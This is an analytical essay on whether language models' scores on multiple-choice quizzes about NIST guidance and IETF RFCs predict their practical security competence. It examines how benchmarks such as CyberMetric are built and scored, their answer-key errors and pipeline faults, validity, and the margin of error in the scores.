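# Whether language models' knowledge of NIST guidance and IETF RFCs predicts their practical security competence

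## The standards, the quizzes and the inference between them

A standards quiz is a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers come from technical guidance, chiefly the publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Requests for Comments (RFCs) that define internet protocols. Researchers use these quizzes to measure what large language models know about computer security. Other people then use the scores to judge how well the models would do security work. The scores support that judgement only if models that know the standards also apply them well.

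*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), a quiz of 10,000 questions, includes one on how often people should change their passwords. Many older guidelines prescribed a change every 30 days. NIST's SP 800-63B recommends a change only after evidence of compromise, because people tend to pick weaker passwords when they know they must soon replace them. Only a few of the models tested in 2024, including GPT-4o, answered correctly.

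Suppose an IT manager sees a model get this question right and lets it rewrite the company's password rules. The model has to find every system that enforces password expiry, notice that a customer's contract still requires it, set up a way to detect leaked passwords, and confirm that the old setting is gone. Knowing NIST's recommendation is enough to decide what the new rule should be, but it does little to help with the other tasks, which the model may or may not do well.

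### What NIST publishes and who must follow it

NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce and has no regulatory powers, so any duty to follow its publications comes from a statute, a White House policy or a contract. NIST's *Publications* catalogue ranges from binding standards to research reports and white papers. Most of the guidance that practitioners encounter is in the Special Publication 800 series (SP 800), which NIST began in 1990 and writes for federal information systems. According to NIST, laws and policies may require federal agencies to comply with a given SP 800 publication or only encourage them to. The series does not apply to national security systems, such as those that command military forces, unless the officials responsible for them approve its use. Private firms may adopt the guidance voluntarily, but a contract can require them to follow it, as with SP 800-171,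 which covers sensitive government information held outside government.

Many SP 800 publications use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. A "shall" marks what a reader has to do to implement that publication correctly. The law may or may not require anyone to implement it, and a quiz question about a "shall" can easily blur the difference between legal requirements and the publication's own.

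Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) carry more force. NIST develops them where industry has no acceptable standard for a government need, and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. NIST's *Compliance FAQs* warn that not every FIPS is mandatory for every agency; each has a section on when it applies. Agencies cannot waive a mandatory FIPS, and the law that imposes it also covers government contractors and state agencies that administer federal programmes such as Medicaid. Under FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules, NIST treats data protected only by unvalidated cryptography as plain text.

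The Cybersecurity Framework is much looser. Version 2.0, which NIST issued in February 2024, is a taxonomy of outcomes that an organisation might want to reach, and it does not prescribe how to reach them. NIST (2024) explains that most organisations use it by choice, although an executive order made it mandatory for federal agencies.

In a compliance notice archived in 2009, NIST told agencies that White House policy required them to follow the SP 800 guidance, but that the guidance generally allowed some latitude, so different security solutions could be equally acceptable. A multiple-choice question has one correct option, so it is better suited to testing a key length or a definition than a recommendation whose right application depends on an agency's mission and operating conditions.

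### RFCs and their requirement words

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, publishes its technical documents as RFCs. The series began in 1969 and now has more than 9,000 entries, according to the IETF's *About RFCs*. Developers, manufacturers and network operators adopt the specifications voluntarily. Each modern RFC has a status. Some are standards, many of which never advance beyond the first official stage, Proposed Standard. Others describe best current practice, report experiments or offer information, and outdated ones may become Historic. RFCs come from five streams, and only the IETF's stream can publish standards.

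People have long confused RFCs with standards. In *Not All RFCs are Standards*, Huitema, Postel and Crocker (1995) complained that many people believed publication as an RFC was itself a form of recognition. They noted that people sometimes leave out a document's status when they quote it, and that vendors might then claim conformance to something that was never a standard. A quiz question that opens with "According to RFC" and a number can encourage the same mistake. The IETF also does not alter the text of an RFC after publication. Corrections go into separate errata, and later RFCs update or replace earlier ones. An answer can therefore match the text of an RFC exactly and still be wrong about current practice.

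A normative requirement in an RFC is a sentence that binds anyone who implements the specification. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119; Bradner, 1997) defines the words that mark how strict a requirement is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD permits a departure for a valid reason, provided the implementer has understood and weighed the full implications. MAY marks an option, but a program that omits the option MUST still work with one that includes it, perhaps with reduced functionality. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174; Leiba, 2017) clarifies that the words have these meanings only in capitals. Leiba also notes that normative text need not use them, so a reader who searches a specification for MUST can miss some of what it requires.

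A model can memorize these definitions, but deciding whether a particular server has a valid reason to ignore a SHOULD takes engineering judgment. Bradner warned that the security effects of disregarding a requirement "may be very subtle", and that most implementers would lack the experience and discussion that had produced the specification.

### What applying a standard involves

A model that knows how NIST regards unvalidated cryptography has a reason to use validated modules when encrypting a federal agency's backups, but it must still work out how to do so. It must first decide whether FIPS 140 applies. The standard applies if the agency has specified cryptographic protection for the data and the system is not a national security system. The model must then work out which parts of the system the requirement covers. The backup program may encrypt files with one software library and protect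 its connection to the storage site with another, and both may need a validated module. Next, the model must install those modules and configure the software to use them. Finally, it must check the result, because a program can fall back on an older library with no visible sign.

A control assessment checks an organisation's safeguards, which NIST calls controls, against NIST guidance. For protocols, a conformance test runs a program and compares its behaviour with a normative requirement. Under White House policy of 2016, a senior official uses the security plan and the control assessment to decide whether a federal system may operate, and explicitly accepts the risk of operating it. Assessors also use judgement, because NIST has asked them to consider the intent of the guidance and the circumstances in which the agency applied it.

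Practical competence means success at security work that produces a result someone can check, such as a correct configuration, a sound audit finding or a program that conforms to the relevant standard.

### Four claims between a score and a judgement

Anyone who moves from a quiz score to a verdict on practical competence relies on four claims, usually without stating them.

1. The questions sample the standards fairly. They cover the parts that matter in practice, and their official answers are right. A quiz fails here if it asks mostly for definitions and document numbers and passes over the requirements that people find difficult to apply.
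2. The score reflects knowledge. A model may instead pick the right option because the other three are implausible, or because it met the question during training. It may also know the answer and lose the mark over the format of its reply.
3. The model uses the knowledge when the task calls for it. A quiz question names its own subject. A configuration file with a 30-day expiry setting contains no hint that NIST has advice on the matter.
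4. Models that know more do better work. Knowledge of standards has to make enough difference to show up when people compare models. If most failures come from botched commands or abandoned tasks, the model with the better score may still do the worse job.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true. A carefully written and honestly scored quiz might measure real knowledge that a model never uses when it edits a firewall rule. Or a model might use everything it knows about the standards but perform little better, because the task depends mainly on reading logs.

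A standards quiz can also rank models correctly by their skill at security work even if knowledge of the standards contributes nothing to that work. Larger and better-trained models tend to score higher on most tests, a broad strength known as general capability, and this could put models in the same order on both the quiz and the work. This might not matter to a buyer who only wants to choose the better of two models, but it should matter a great deal to a developer who plans to train a model on NIST documents in the hope of better audits. That plan depends on transfer, which means that knowledge shown in the quiz has to improve performance in the work.

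### Reliability and three kinds of validity

Psychologists and educators have long faced the same problem with examinations for people, and their terms are useful here.

A test is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when only irrelevant details of the testing change. A kitchen scale is reliable if a bag of flour weighs the same at either end of the counter. Tihanyi and colleagues found that one model's score on their quiz could move by three or four percentage points between runs, because a model's output is partly random. With that much variation, a two-point lead from a single run is weak evidence that one model knows more than another.

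Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An arithmetic test made up of long stories may measure reading instead. Its scores can be perfectly repeatable and still understate the ability of a child who calculates well but reads slowly. For a standards quiz, the main concern is that scores may overstate a model's knowledge because the model is good at multiple-choice questions.

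Predictive validity is how strongly test scores relate to a separate measure of performance. One could measure the predictive validity of a written driving test by comparing people's scores with their later accident records, but not by reading the questions and finding them sensible. Measuring it for a standards quiz requires testing the same models on both the quiz and independently graded practical tasks.

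A test's incremental validity is how much it improves a prediction based on other measures. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it adds almost nothing once you know a child's age. Similarly, general capability may improve language models' performance on both quizzes and practical security tasks, so a quiz could have high predictive validity but hardly any incremental validity.

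### The inference in practice

People do infer practical security competence from quiz scores, with varying care. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, tested several of IBM's Granite models on the CyberMetric quiz and compared them with other models of similar size. About a fifth of the quiz's questions are in its category for NIST guidelines and RFCs. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0 averaged 83.61% across the quiz's four question sets. Red Hat concluded that Granite 3.0 and 3.3 were "the most reliable 8B-class models for cybersecurity tasks" and highly suitable for organisations that run models on their own hardware.

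The quiz was the evaluation's only cybersecurity task. Red Hat seems to have used "reliable" to mean that accuracy fell by less than three points between the set of 80 questions and the set of 10,000. It called this steadiness essential for reasoning in "long-context cybersecurity scenarios", where a model must handle a lot of text at once. But the larger set only adds more short questions. Red Hat had even cut the text the models could handle at once from 131,072 tokens (word fragments) to 4,096 to fit them on a single graphics card, because the questions were short. Granite's scores may be accurate, and it may be good at security work, but the scores don't establish that it is. The quiz's creators had cautioned against using it to draw general conclusions about machines' problem-solving skills.

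*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) uses quiz scores more carefully. It simulates whether language models save money in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. To set how often a model answers correctly in the simulation, Casoria and colleagues averaged the reported accuracy of each of 71 models across six benchmarks that rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, including CyberMetric. They then picked representative values, from 0.92 for a strong commercial model down to 0.45 for a weak self-hosted one.

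Their formula shows how much depends on that number. Let *E* be the model's accuracy, *η* the fraction of the usual time that an analyst spends when the model is right, and *β* the extra time, again as a fraction, that a wrong answer wastes before the analyst redoes the task. The time per task, relative to working without the model, is then

*Eη* + (1 − *E*)(1 + *β*).

In their cautious reference case, *η* and *β* are both 0.75, and the expression reduces to 1.75 − *E*. Each additional percentage point of benchmark accuracy therefore cuts analysts' working time by one percentage point. A model at 0.92 saves 17% of that time, a model at 0.58 adds 17%, and the break-even point is 0.75. These figures exclude spending on technology and training. If the model that scored 0.92 on the benchmarks were right only three times in four on real alerts, it would save no time.

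The simulation also uses the same accuracy figure for three different jobs: sorting alerts, analysing them and writing up the findings. Success at picking one option out of four is especially weak evidence of the ability to write up findings. Casoria and colleagues call the benchmarks imperfect proxies and present their values as illustrative. They run the simulation over the full range of possible accuracies so that an organisation can use its own figure, and they want to validate their model with data from a working operations centre. The break-even point doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark, since it follows from the costs of right and wrong answers. However, the simulation relies solely on benchmark scores to determine which models exceed that point.

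## How a standards document becomes a quiz question

CyberMetric describes how its questions were produced and reports how many came from NIST guidelines and RFCs. One language model wrote the questions, several others filtered them, and human experts checked part of the resulting set.

### From 100,000 pages to 10,000 questions

Tihanyi and colleagues collected over 100,000 pages of security documents, including NIST standards, RFCs, research papers and publicly available books. They extracted the text, leaving out pictures, references, appendices and front matter, and cut it into chunks of 8,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then wrote ten four-option questions for each chunk. The fixed number kept short documents from filling the quiz with near-duplicates.

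GPT-3.5 produced 11,000 questions. Falcon-180B, an open model, removed 1.7% of them for errors in grammar or meaning, and human reviewers spent more than 30 hours removing another 2.3%, which left 10,560. A grammar-correction model then picked out 230 with faulty English, and Falcon-180B searched for questions that make no sense without their source, such as those containing "According to Figure 1". After repairs and removals, 10,470 questions remained.

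Until then, nobody had checked whether the official answers were right. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, checked all 10,470 questions, and human experts spent over 200 hours reviewing the ones flagged. After the experts had dealt with the faults and cut some redundant questions, exactly 10,000 remained. However, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) counted 10,180 in the released file in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks.

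Most of the source text apparently never produced a question. At ten questions per chunk, 11,000 questions come from 1,100 chunks, or 8.8 million tokens. That averages 88 tokens for each of the 100,000 pages, while a full page of a standard usually has several hundred. Tihanyi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They sort the final 10,000 questions as follows.

| Category | Questions |
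|---|---|
| NIST guidelines / RFC documents | 2,000 |
| Cryptography | 1,500 |
| Information security / information governance | 1,500 |
| Compliance / disaster recovery | 1,500 |
| Cloud security / identity management | 1,500 |
| Penetration testing / ethical hacking | 1,000 |
| Network security / IoT security | 1,000 |

Six of these categories are subjects, while "NIST guidelines / RFC documents" describes where a question came from. A question based on NIST's cryptographic guidance could go there or under cryptography, so the quiz may contain more than 2,000 questions about standards. The category also combines advice to managers with details of network protocols, and a model could easily be good at one and poor at the other.

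### The scores and the missing breakdown

Tihanyi and colleagues tested 25 models on the full quiz and three subsets of it. These are the accuracies of eight of the models, in per cent.

| Model | 80 questions | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.25 | 93.40 | 91.25 | 88.89 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.25 | 93.30 | 91.00 | 88.50 |
| Gemini-pro 1.0 | 90.00 | 85.05 | 84.00 | 87.50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 92.50 | 91.80 | 91.10 | 87.00 |
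| Falcon-180B-Chat | 90.00 | 87.80 | 87.10 | 87.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.00 | 87.30 | 88.10 | 80.30 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 78.75 | 78.40 | 76.40 | 74.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.25 | 76.20 | 73.05 | 71.25 |

GPT-3.5 missed almost a fifth of the quiz questions it had written, presumably because it had the source text when it wrote them but answered from memory. GPT-4o, Mixtral and GPT-4-turbo, which checked the answers, have the three highest scores on the set of 2,000 questions. If a checking model shared one of GPT-3.5's mistakes, it would not flag the question and would later be marked correct for the same wrong answer. This probably gave the three models only a small advantage, because they also lead on the 500 questions that experts fully checked.

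The paper gives no separate accuracy for the 2,000 NIST and RFC questions, and the overall score leaves a wide range of possibilities. GPT-4o got 1,111 of the 10,000 questions wrong. Its accuracy on the NIST and RFC questions would be 44% if all those errors fell in that category and 100% if none did, though neither extreme is likely.

No one appears to have published the missing figure since. Berriche and colleagues report a single accuracy score for each model on the 500-question set. The UK government's evaluation suite includes all four sets from Tihanyi and colleagues and lists nine subject domains for them, none of which is NIST guidance or RFCs.

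A good overall score can hide a weakness in formal standards. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) compared models on CyberMetric's 80 questions and on questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. The best models scored nearly perfectly on CyberMetric, but on ISA/IEC 62443 only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 81%, reached the 80% that professional certificates typically require. The newest models tested date from 2025, and ISA/IEC 62443 is discussed less online than NIST's guidance, so the gap may be much smaller for NIST and RFC questions.

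### What four questions demand

Tihanyi and colleagues print some of their questions, though without the answer options. Four of them show how much the demands vary.

One question is, "Which document provides the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography?" Elliptic curve cryptography is a family of methods for encrypting and signing data with fairly short keys, and several documents could qualify. According to NIST's *Elliptic Curve Cryptography ECC*, FIPS 186 covers digital signatures and SP 800-56A covers key establishment. In February 2023 NIST added SP 800-186, which covers the curves. A model can tell which document is meant only from the answer options. An engineer can look up a title in seconds, and would gain more from knowing which of the three documents applies to the program at hand.

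Another question asks for the essential requirement for keeping the DLIES encryption scheme secure. The answer comes from a 2023 guideline by the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. One prime number must have at least 3,000 bits and another at least 250. Tihanyi and colleagues found that even expert analysts often struggle with this question, and the explanation in their own paper gives the smaller figure as 250 bits in one sentence and 256 in the next. Someone configuring the scheme would be wise to copy the numbers from the guideline, so a model that remembers them saves a short search.

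A third question is about what NIST recommends "for creating a strong password". A model only has to recognise a recommendation among four options. The question does not specify the revision of the guidance, the kind of account, or whether users also log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. These details can decide which recommendation applies in practice.

To answer the last example, a model must calculate the CIDR equivalent of the subnet mask 255.255.248.0. A subnet mask marks which part of an internet address identifies the network, and CIDR notation gives the length of that part in bits. In binary, 255 is eight ones and 248 is five ones followed by three zeros, so the answer is 8 + 8 + 5 + 0 = 21, written /21. Many of the models tested in 2024 got such questions wrong unless they had a tool to calculate with. Network administrators make this conversion when they write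 firewall rules, so the question is closer to real work than the other three, although administrators must also know which network the rule should admit.

Calculations are rare in the quiz. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify a sample of questions from all eight benchmarks as either knowledge-oriented or analytical. A person can answer a knowledge-oriented question by recalling a fact, a definition, a standard parameter or a step in a procedure. By majority vote, the models classified over 95% of the sampled CyberMetric questions as knowledge-oriented. This figure is an estimate because language models did the classifying, but it fits the printed examples.

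### What the process leaves out

GPT-3.5 worked on one chunk at a time, so it could not base a question on two documents, or on two distant parts of the same one. A protocol specification may state a rule and then give an exception fifty pages later, and a later RFC may change both. A question based only on the first passage will omit the exception and any later changes. In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticised cutting text by token count, citing CyberMetric as an example, because it can separate a passage from its context. They divided their own sources by chapter, which keeps a passage with its immediate surroundings but not with an exception in another chapter.

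The quiz also leaves out conflicts between documents, for the same reason. CyberMetric draws on both NIST and BSI guidance, and each body sets its own minimum key lengths. A company that supplies both the American and the German government needs a configuration that meets both sets of minimums. A question written from a single chunk can test what one body prescribes, but it will not test how to reconcile the two.

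The process also has little room for tailoring, NIST's term for adjusting a standard set of controls to an organisation's mission, systems and risks. The right choice depends on facts about the organisation that the standard does not contain. To test tailoring, GPT-3.5 would have had to invent a plausible organisation and write a question about it with exactly one defensible answer. Reviewers would probably have removed many such questions anyway, since they were screening out questions with more than one correct answer.

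Leaving out figures and appendices creates a simpler problem. Many RFCs use a diagram to define the layout of a packet, the unit in which data crosses a network, and a programmer has to read that diagram correctly. Tihanyi and colleagues had to remove questions that referred to a missing figure, but they did not replace them with questions that included it. Leaving out appendices could remove even more important material. In the 2013 revision of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, the controls are in an appendix. The CyberMetric paper does not list its source documents, so it is unclear whether the quiz omits these controls.

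### Four kinds of error

When the experts reviewed the flagged questions, they found that many were inaccurate or imprecise. Tihanyi and colleagues describe four kinds of fault. Some questions had several correct answers. Others still referred to text the reader could not see, with phrases such as "In chapter 4" or "In the author's opinion". Some relied on reputable, widely followed sources that were wrong. And some answers were out of date. For example, a 2015 source gave Apache as the most widely used web server, but by 2024 it was Nginx.

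Outdated answers matter most for a standards quiz because NIST and the IETF keep revising or replacing their documents. Before February 2023, FIPS 186-4 was a good answer to a question about where NIST recommends elliptic curves. If the answer key still listed it after that, a model that knew to choose the newer SP 800-186 would lose a mark, so better knowledge would lower its score. Question writers could avoid much of this problem by including a revision number and a date, as in "Under FIPS 186-4, published in 2013".

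Experts checked every question in the sets of 80 and 500. The specialists on the panel each had at least ten years' experience and recognised professional certificates. For the full 10,000, Tihanyi and colleagues say only that experts validated most of the questions, and they estimate that 2–3% (200 to 300 questions) still have one of the four faults. They give no separate estimate for the NIST and RFC questions.

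Later papers describe this checking in incompatible ways. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, used only the 500-question set, on the grounds that the larger sets had no additional human validation. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes the 2,000-question set as "expert-validated". According to the original account, experts reviewed part of the larger sets, mostly questions that a model had marked as doubtful, which is more validation than the first paper reports and less than the second implies.

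To support their error estimate, Tihanyi and colleagues compared accuracy on the larger and smaller sets. They reasoned that a large gap, such as 30%, would suggest many wrong answers in the larger set. GPT-4o scored only 4.5 points lower on the 10,000 questions than on the 500, and they attribute part of such declines to the larger set's higher share of questions on recent guidance. The comparison rules out a very high error rate, but scores vary too much between runs for it to distinguish 2% from 5%.

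The evidence for the 500-question set is better. Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which at least half the models with a readable answer chose the same option other than the official answer. They found none among the 500 CyberMetric questions, compared with 216 of 2,189 in SecEval, another quiz. So the official answers in the smaller set are probably sound in general. This method can't detect an outdated answer if the models learned from the same old documents, because they would agree with it.

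### How other question sets differ

SecEval also used GPT-4 to write questions from textbooks, official documentation and industry standards. Unlike CyberMetric, SecEval allows questions to have several correct options, and Berriche and colleagues count 927 such questions. One asks which controls would secure communication between a mobile application and its servers. This format suits security work better, because one safeguard is seldom enough, but it makes the official answers harder to get right. For example, an automated check by Berriche and colleagues found that the official answer to a question about web requests that change data omitted at least one option that published guidance supports.

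Security experts designed many of SecBench's questions for a contest, and the rest come from openly available material, according to Kassianik and colleagues. The full set has 47,910 questions in Chinese and English. Its makers have released only 3,000, among which Berriche and colleagues found 661 multiple-choice questions in English. Although people wrote much of the benchmark, more than 95% of the questions sampled from this English portion were knowledge-oriented rather than analytical.

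CTIBench covers threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. Kassianik and colleagues report that its 2,500 multiple-choice questions draw on NIST frameworks, as well as European data protection law, formats for sharing threat data, and catalogues of attack techniques. A high score could therefore come mainly from familiarity with those catalogues.

In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) used language models to both write and check the questions for RedSage-Bench. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, wrote questions from security frameworks, hacking tutorials and software manuals. Models from the same pair then checked each question against a list of criteria and scored those that passed from 0 to 10. The researchers kept questions that scored above 8, drew a balanced sample of 30,000 and had people audit some at random.

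At least one question got through with a wrong answer. It asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. Under RFC 791, which defines the packet format, the total length includes both, so the answer is 52 bytes, but Berriche and colleagues found that the official answer was 60. The question is in the "skills" section of RedSage-Bench, although it requires only knowing a definition and adding two numbers. In their sample, over 95% of the benchmark's questions were knowledge-oriented, even though it has separate sections for skills and tools.

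### Factual, conceptual and procedural knowledge

Wang and colleagues designed their question set, CSEBenchmark, to distinguish between kinds of knowledge. They started from three public guides to what a security professional should learn and divided the contents into 345 knowledge points. Two practitioners labelled each point, and a more experienced expert settled their disagreements. They classed 121 points as factual, which a person needs to memorise, 136 as conceptual, which require understanding principles, and 88 as procedural, which require practice. For example, the codes that web servers return are factual, and the network analysis tool Wireshark is procedural.

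GPT-4-turbo wrote 11,743 questions from material chosen to suit each type of question, such as official documentation for procedural points. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, leaving 11,468. People with security expertise then answered every question without seeing the source. Where their answer differed from the official answer, a senior expert decided. This took 672 hours, or about three and a half minutes per question.

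The reviewers found faults in 1,726 questions, 15% of the total. Of these, 384 had the wrong official answer, 298 had several correct options, 149 had no correct option, and 261 lacked necessary context. Most of the others were barely related to their topic or had wrong options that were too obvious. Wang and colleagues repaired 1,308 questions and deleted 418, leaving 11,050. The estimate of 2–3% for CyberMetric therefore looks somewhat optimistic. A stronger model than GPT-3.5 wrote the questions that Wang and colleagues checked, yet 831 of them (7%) had no single correct answer or the wrong official one. CyberMetric's experts concentrated on questions that other models had flagged, so they could have missed faults that a person answering every question would notice.

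Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, giving a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly in five separate runs and with the correct option in each of the four positions. The final set has 660 factual, 2,386 conceptual and 8,004 procedural questions, so the overall score mostly reflects procedural knowledge. These are the accuracies by question type for five of the models, in per cent.

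| Model | Factual | Conceptual | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.85 | 94.84 | 81.83 | 85.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.24 | 94.26 | 81.37 | 84.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.42 | 93.34 | 75.00 | 80.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 86.82 | 86.25 | 61.62 | 68.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.00 | 78.54 | 43.09 | 52.95 |

Every model did worst on procedural questions. The gap between factual and procedural accuracy was 13 points for GPT-4o and 37 for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model tested. The factual scores alone make the two models look much closer than they are. A standards quiz that mostly tests recall could understate differences between models in the same way.

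Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar subjects. Models did well on procedures for common commands such as ping, which tests whether another computer responds, and badly on specialised tools for forensics and penetration testing. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data contains less about those tools. Factual questions about equally little-known subjects might be just as difficult. The procedural questions are also multiple-choice, so a model has to recognise the right command but doesn't have to run it.

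The type of knowledge tested made much less difference to how the models ranked. The rank correlation between factual and procedural scores, calculated from the published accuracies of all 12 models, is about 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. A purely factual quiz would therefore have predicted well which of these models did best on the procedural questions. More capable models could simply do better on both kinds of question, even if knowing the facts doesn't help with the procedures.

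Wang and colleagues tested for a direct effect of knowledge by identifying what individual models did not know, supplying it, and retesting them on three existing benchmarks covering two kinds of security task. In the best case, this corrected 84% of the answers a model had got wrong. So models sometimes failed because they lacked knowledge that they could use once they had it. However, the models were given the relevant knowledge, and a model working alone would have to select it for itself.

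## How answers become a score, and what can distort it

A quiz score depends on what the model knows, but also on the software that asks the questions and marks the replies. In their September 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues treat a score as the output of five stages. For a model *m*, the score is

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*)))).

The formula works from the inside out:

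- *D* is the dataset: the questions, their options and the official answers.
- *P* is the prompt, the text that presents each question to the model and tells it how to reply.
- *I* is inference, in which the model writes its reply under settings such as a maximum length and a degree of randomness.
- *E* is extraction and scoring. A program looks for the chosen option in the reply and compares it with the official answer.
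- *A* is aggregation, which combines the marks into one number, usually the percentage correct.

CyberMetric includes a question about the subnet mask 255.255.248.0, for which the right answer is /21. A model might do the binary arithmetic correctly and end its reply with "so the prefix is /21". If /21 is option C and the extraction program searches only for "ANSWER: C", the program will mark the reply wrong.

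Such faults can change scores greatly. SecEval limits replies to five tokens, but the service through which Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The scoring program then searched the error messages for the letters A to D, found a few that happened to match the correct answers, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the score was 81.4%. In one CTIBench task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The released program ignored unreadable answers and reported a score of 100%, but the score is 0.2% when all 1,000 questions are counted.

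### How the audit worked

Berriche and colleagues tested 10 models on 23 tasks, with 48,662 questions in total. For CyberMetric, they used the 500-question set. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are proprietary. Anyone can download the other eight models, including four that their developers specialised for security.

The researchers ran eight benchmarks as released and checked each for 15 kinds of failure. They found failures in 34 of the 120 possible combinations. When a fault affected only extraction, scoring or aggregation, they could measure its effect exactly by rescoring the stored replies. Changes to the prompt or the inference settings required new replies.

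Benchmark makers often leave out details that others need to repeat a test. Eight benchmarks had nine settings each, such as the length limit and the extraction rule, for a total of 72. The documentation did not specify 36 of these settings and conflicted with the released material on another eight.

The auditors then reran everything through a common testing program, which standardised these settings wherever the benchmark's purpose allowed. For this rerun, GPT-5.4 identified the answer in each reply and judged whether it was correct. Because GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, Sonnet 4.6 regraded the replies from the nine models other than itself, including GPT-5.4. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 0.22 points higher under its own grading than under Sonnet 4.6's.

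### A stray X and a missing setting

CyberMetric's released prompt includes the instruction "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X is a placeholder for a letter from A to D. Four of the ten models mishandled the placeholder. Foundation-Sec gave an empty reply to 490 of the 500 questions, and Primus-Nemotron to 401. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, and Primus-Merged continued writing the instructions on 343. The scoring program marked all these replies wrong. When the auditors removed the placeholder, all four models gave valid answers.

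Three of the four are security-specialised models, so anyone who relied on the released program could have concluded that specialising a model for security had destroyed its knowledge of the subject.

A second fault is that Tihanyi and colleagues' code does not set the temperature of 1.0 specified in their paper. That temperature lets a model sometimes choose a less likely next token, but with the code's settings the models chose the likeliest token every time. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with the code's settings and 57.2% with the paper's, gaining 237 correct answers and losing 37. It probably knew no more in the second run, but the randomness helped it stop repeating the instructions and give an answer. For the six models that could handle the prompt, the same change moved scores by no more than three points.

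The remaining failure that Berriche and colleagues record for CyberMetric is its heavy reliance on recall, which better software cannot fix.

### Scores and ranks after standardisation

The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the 500 questions before and after standardisation. A positive number in the last column means the model moved up the ranking.

| Model | Released version | Standardised | Change in rank |
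|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 | 4.0 | 95.2 | +5 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 19.2 | 93.4 | +2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 | −2 |
| GPT-OSS | 86.4 | 92.0 | −1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | −3 |
| Primus-Merged | 17.2 | 86.0 | −1 |
| Foundation-Sec | 1.0 | 85.2 | 0 |

The average rose from 59.4% to 92.3%. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.73, but nearly all the changes in rank come from repairing the four broken models. Among the other six, only GPT-OSS and RedSage-Qwen3 changed places. CyberMetric therefore ranks models fairly consistently as long as they can follow its prompt.

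Rankings on other benchmarks were less stable. On SecEval, the correlation between the original and standardised rankings was 0.03, so the two were almost unrelated. On the computer security questions from MMLU, a widely used general test, it was −0.47, so the order partly reversed. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

The auditors acknowledge that the standardised scores also depend on choices other researchers could reasonably make differently. One is whether to read the answer from the model's written reply or to compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% using written replies and 86.6% using probabilities, while Qwen3.6 did much better using written replies.

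### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Suppose that a model knows a fraction *K* of the answers and picks blindly on the rest. Its expected score *p* is *K* + (1 − *K*)/4, and solving for *K* gives

*K* = (4*p* − 1)/3.

If one guess in four is correct, a score of 90% corresponds to answering about 87% of the questions correctly without guessing. On a 500-question quiz, the model would answer 433 questions this way and guess about 17 of the remaining 67 correctly, for a total of 450.

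The correction lowers weak models' scores more, since a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. It never changes the models' ranking. It widens every gap between scores by a third, so a one-point lead becomes 1.3 points, but the margin of error grows by the same factor.

Models seldom guess completely at random. If a model can always rule out two of the four options, it will guess correctly half the time, so a score of 90% means it knows only 80% of the answers. The standard correction may therefore be too small when the wrong options are easy to spot.

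### How much a lead of one point means

The 500 questions are a sample of those someone could have written, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 500, this is 1.34 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.6 points either way, so the 95% confidence interval is 87.4% to 92.6%.

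At the same score, the margin of error is 6.6 points on CyberMetric's 80-question set and 0.6 points on the full 10,000. A separate score for NIST and RFC questions would be based on fewer questions. If they make up a fifth of the 500-question set, as they do of the full quiz, there are about 100 of them and the margin is nearly six points.

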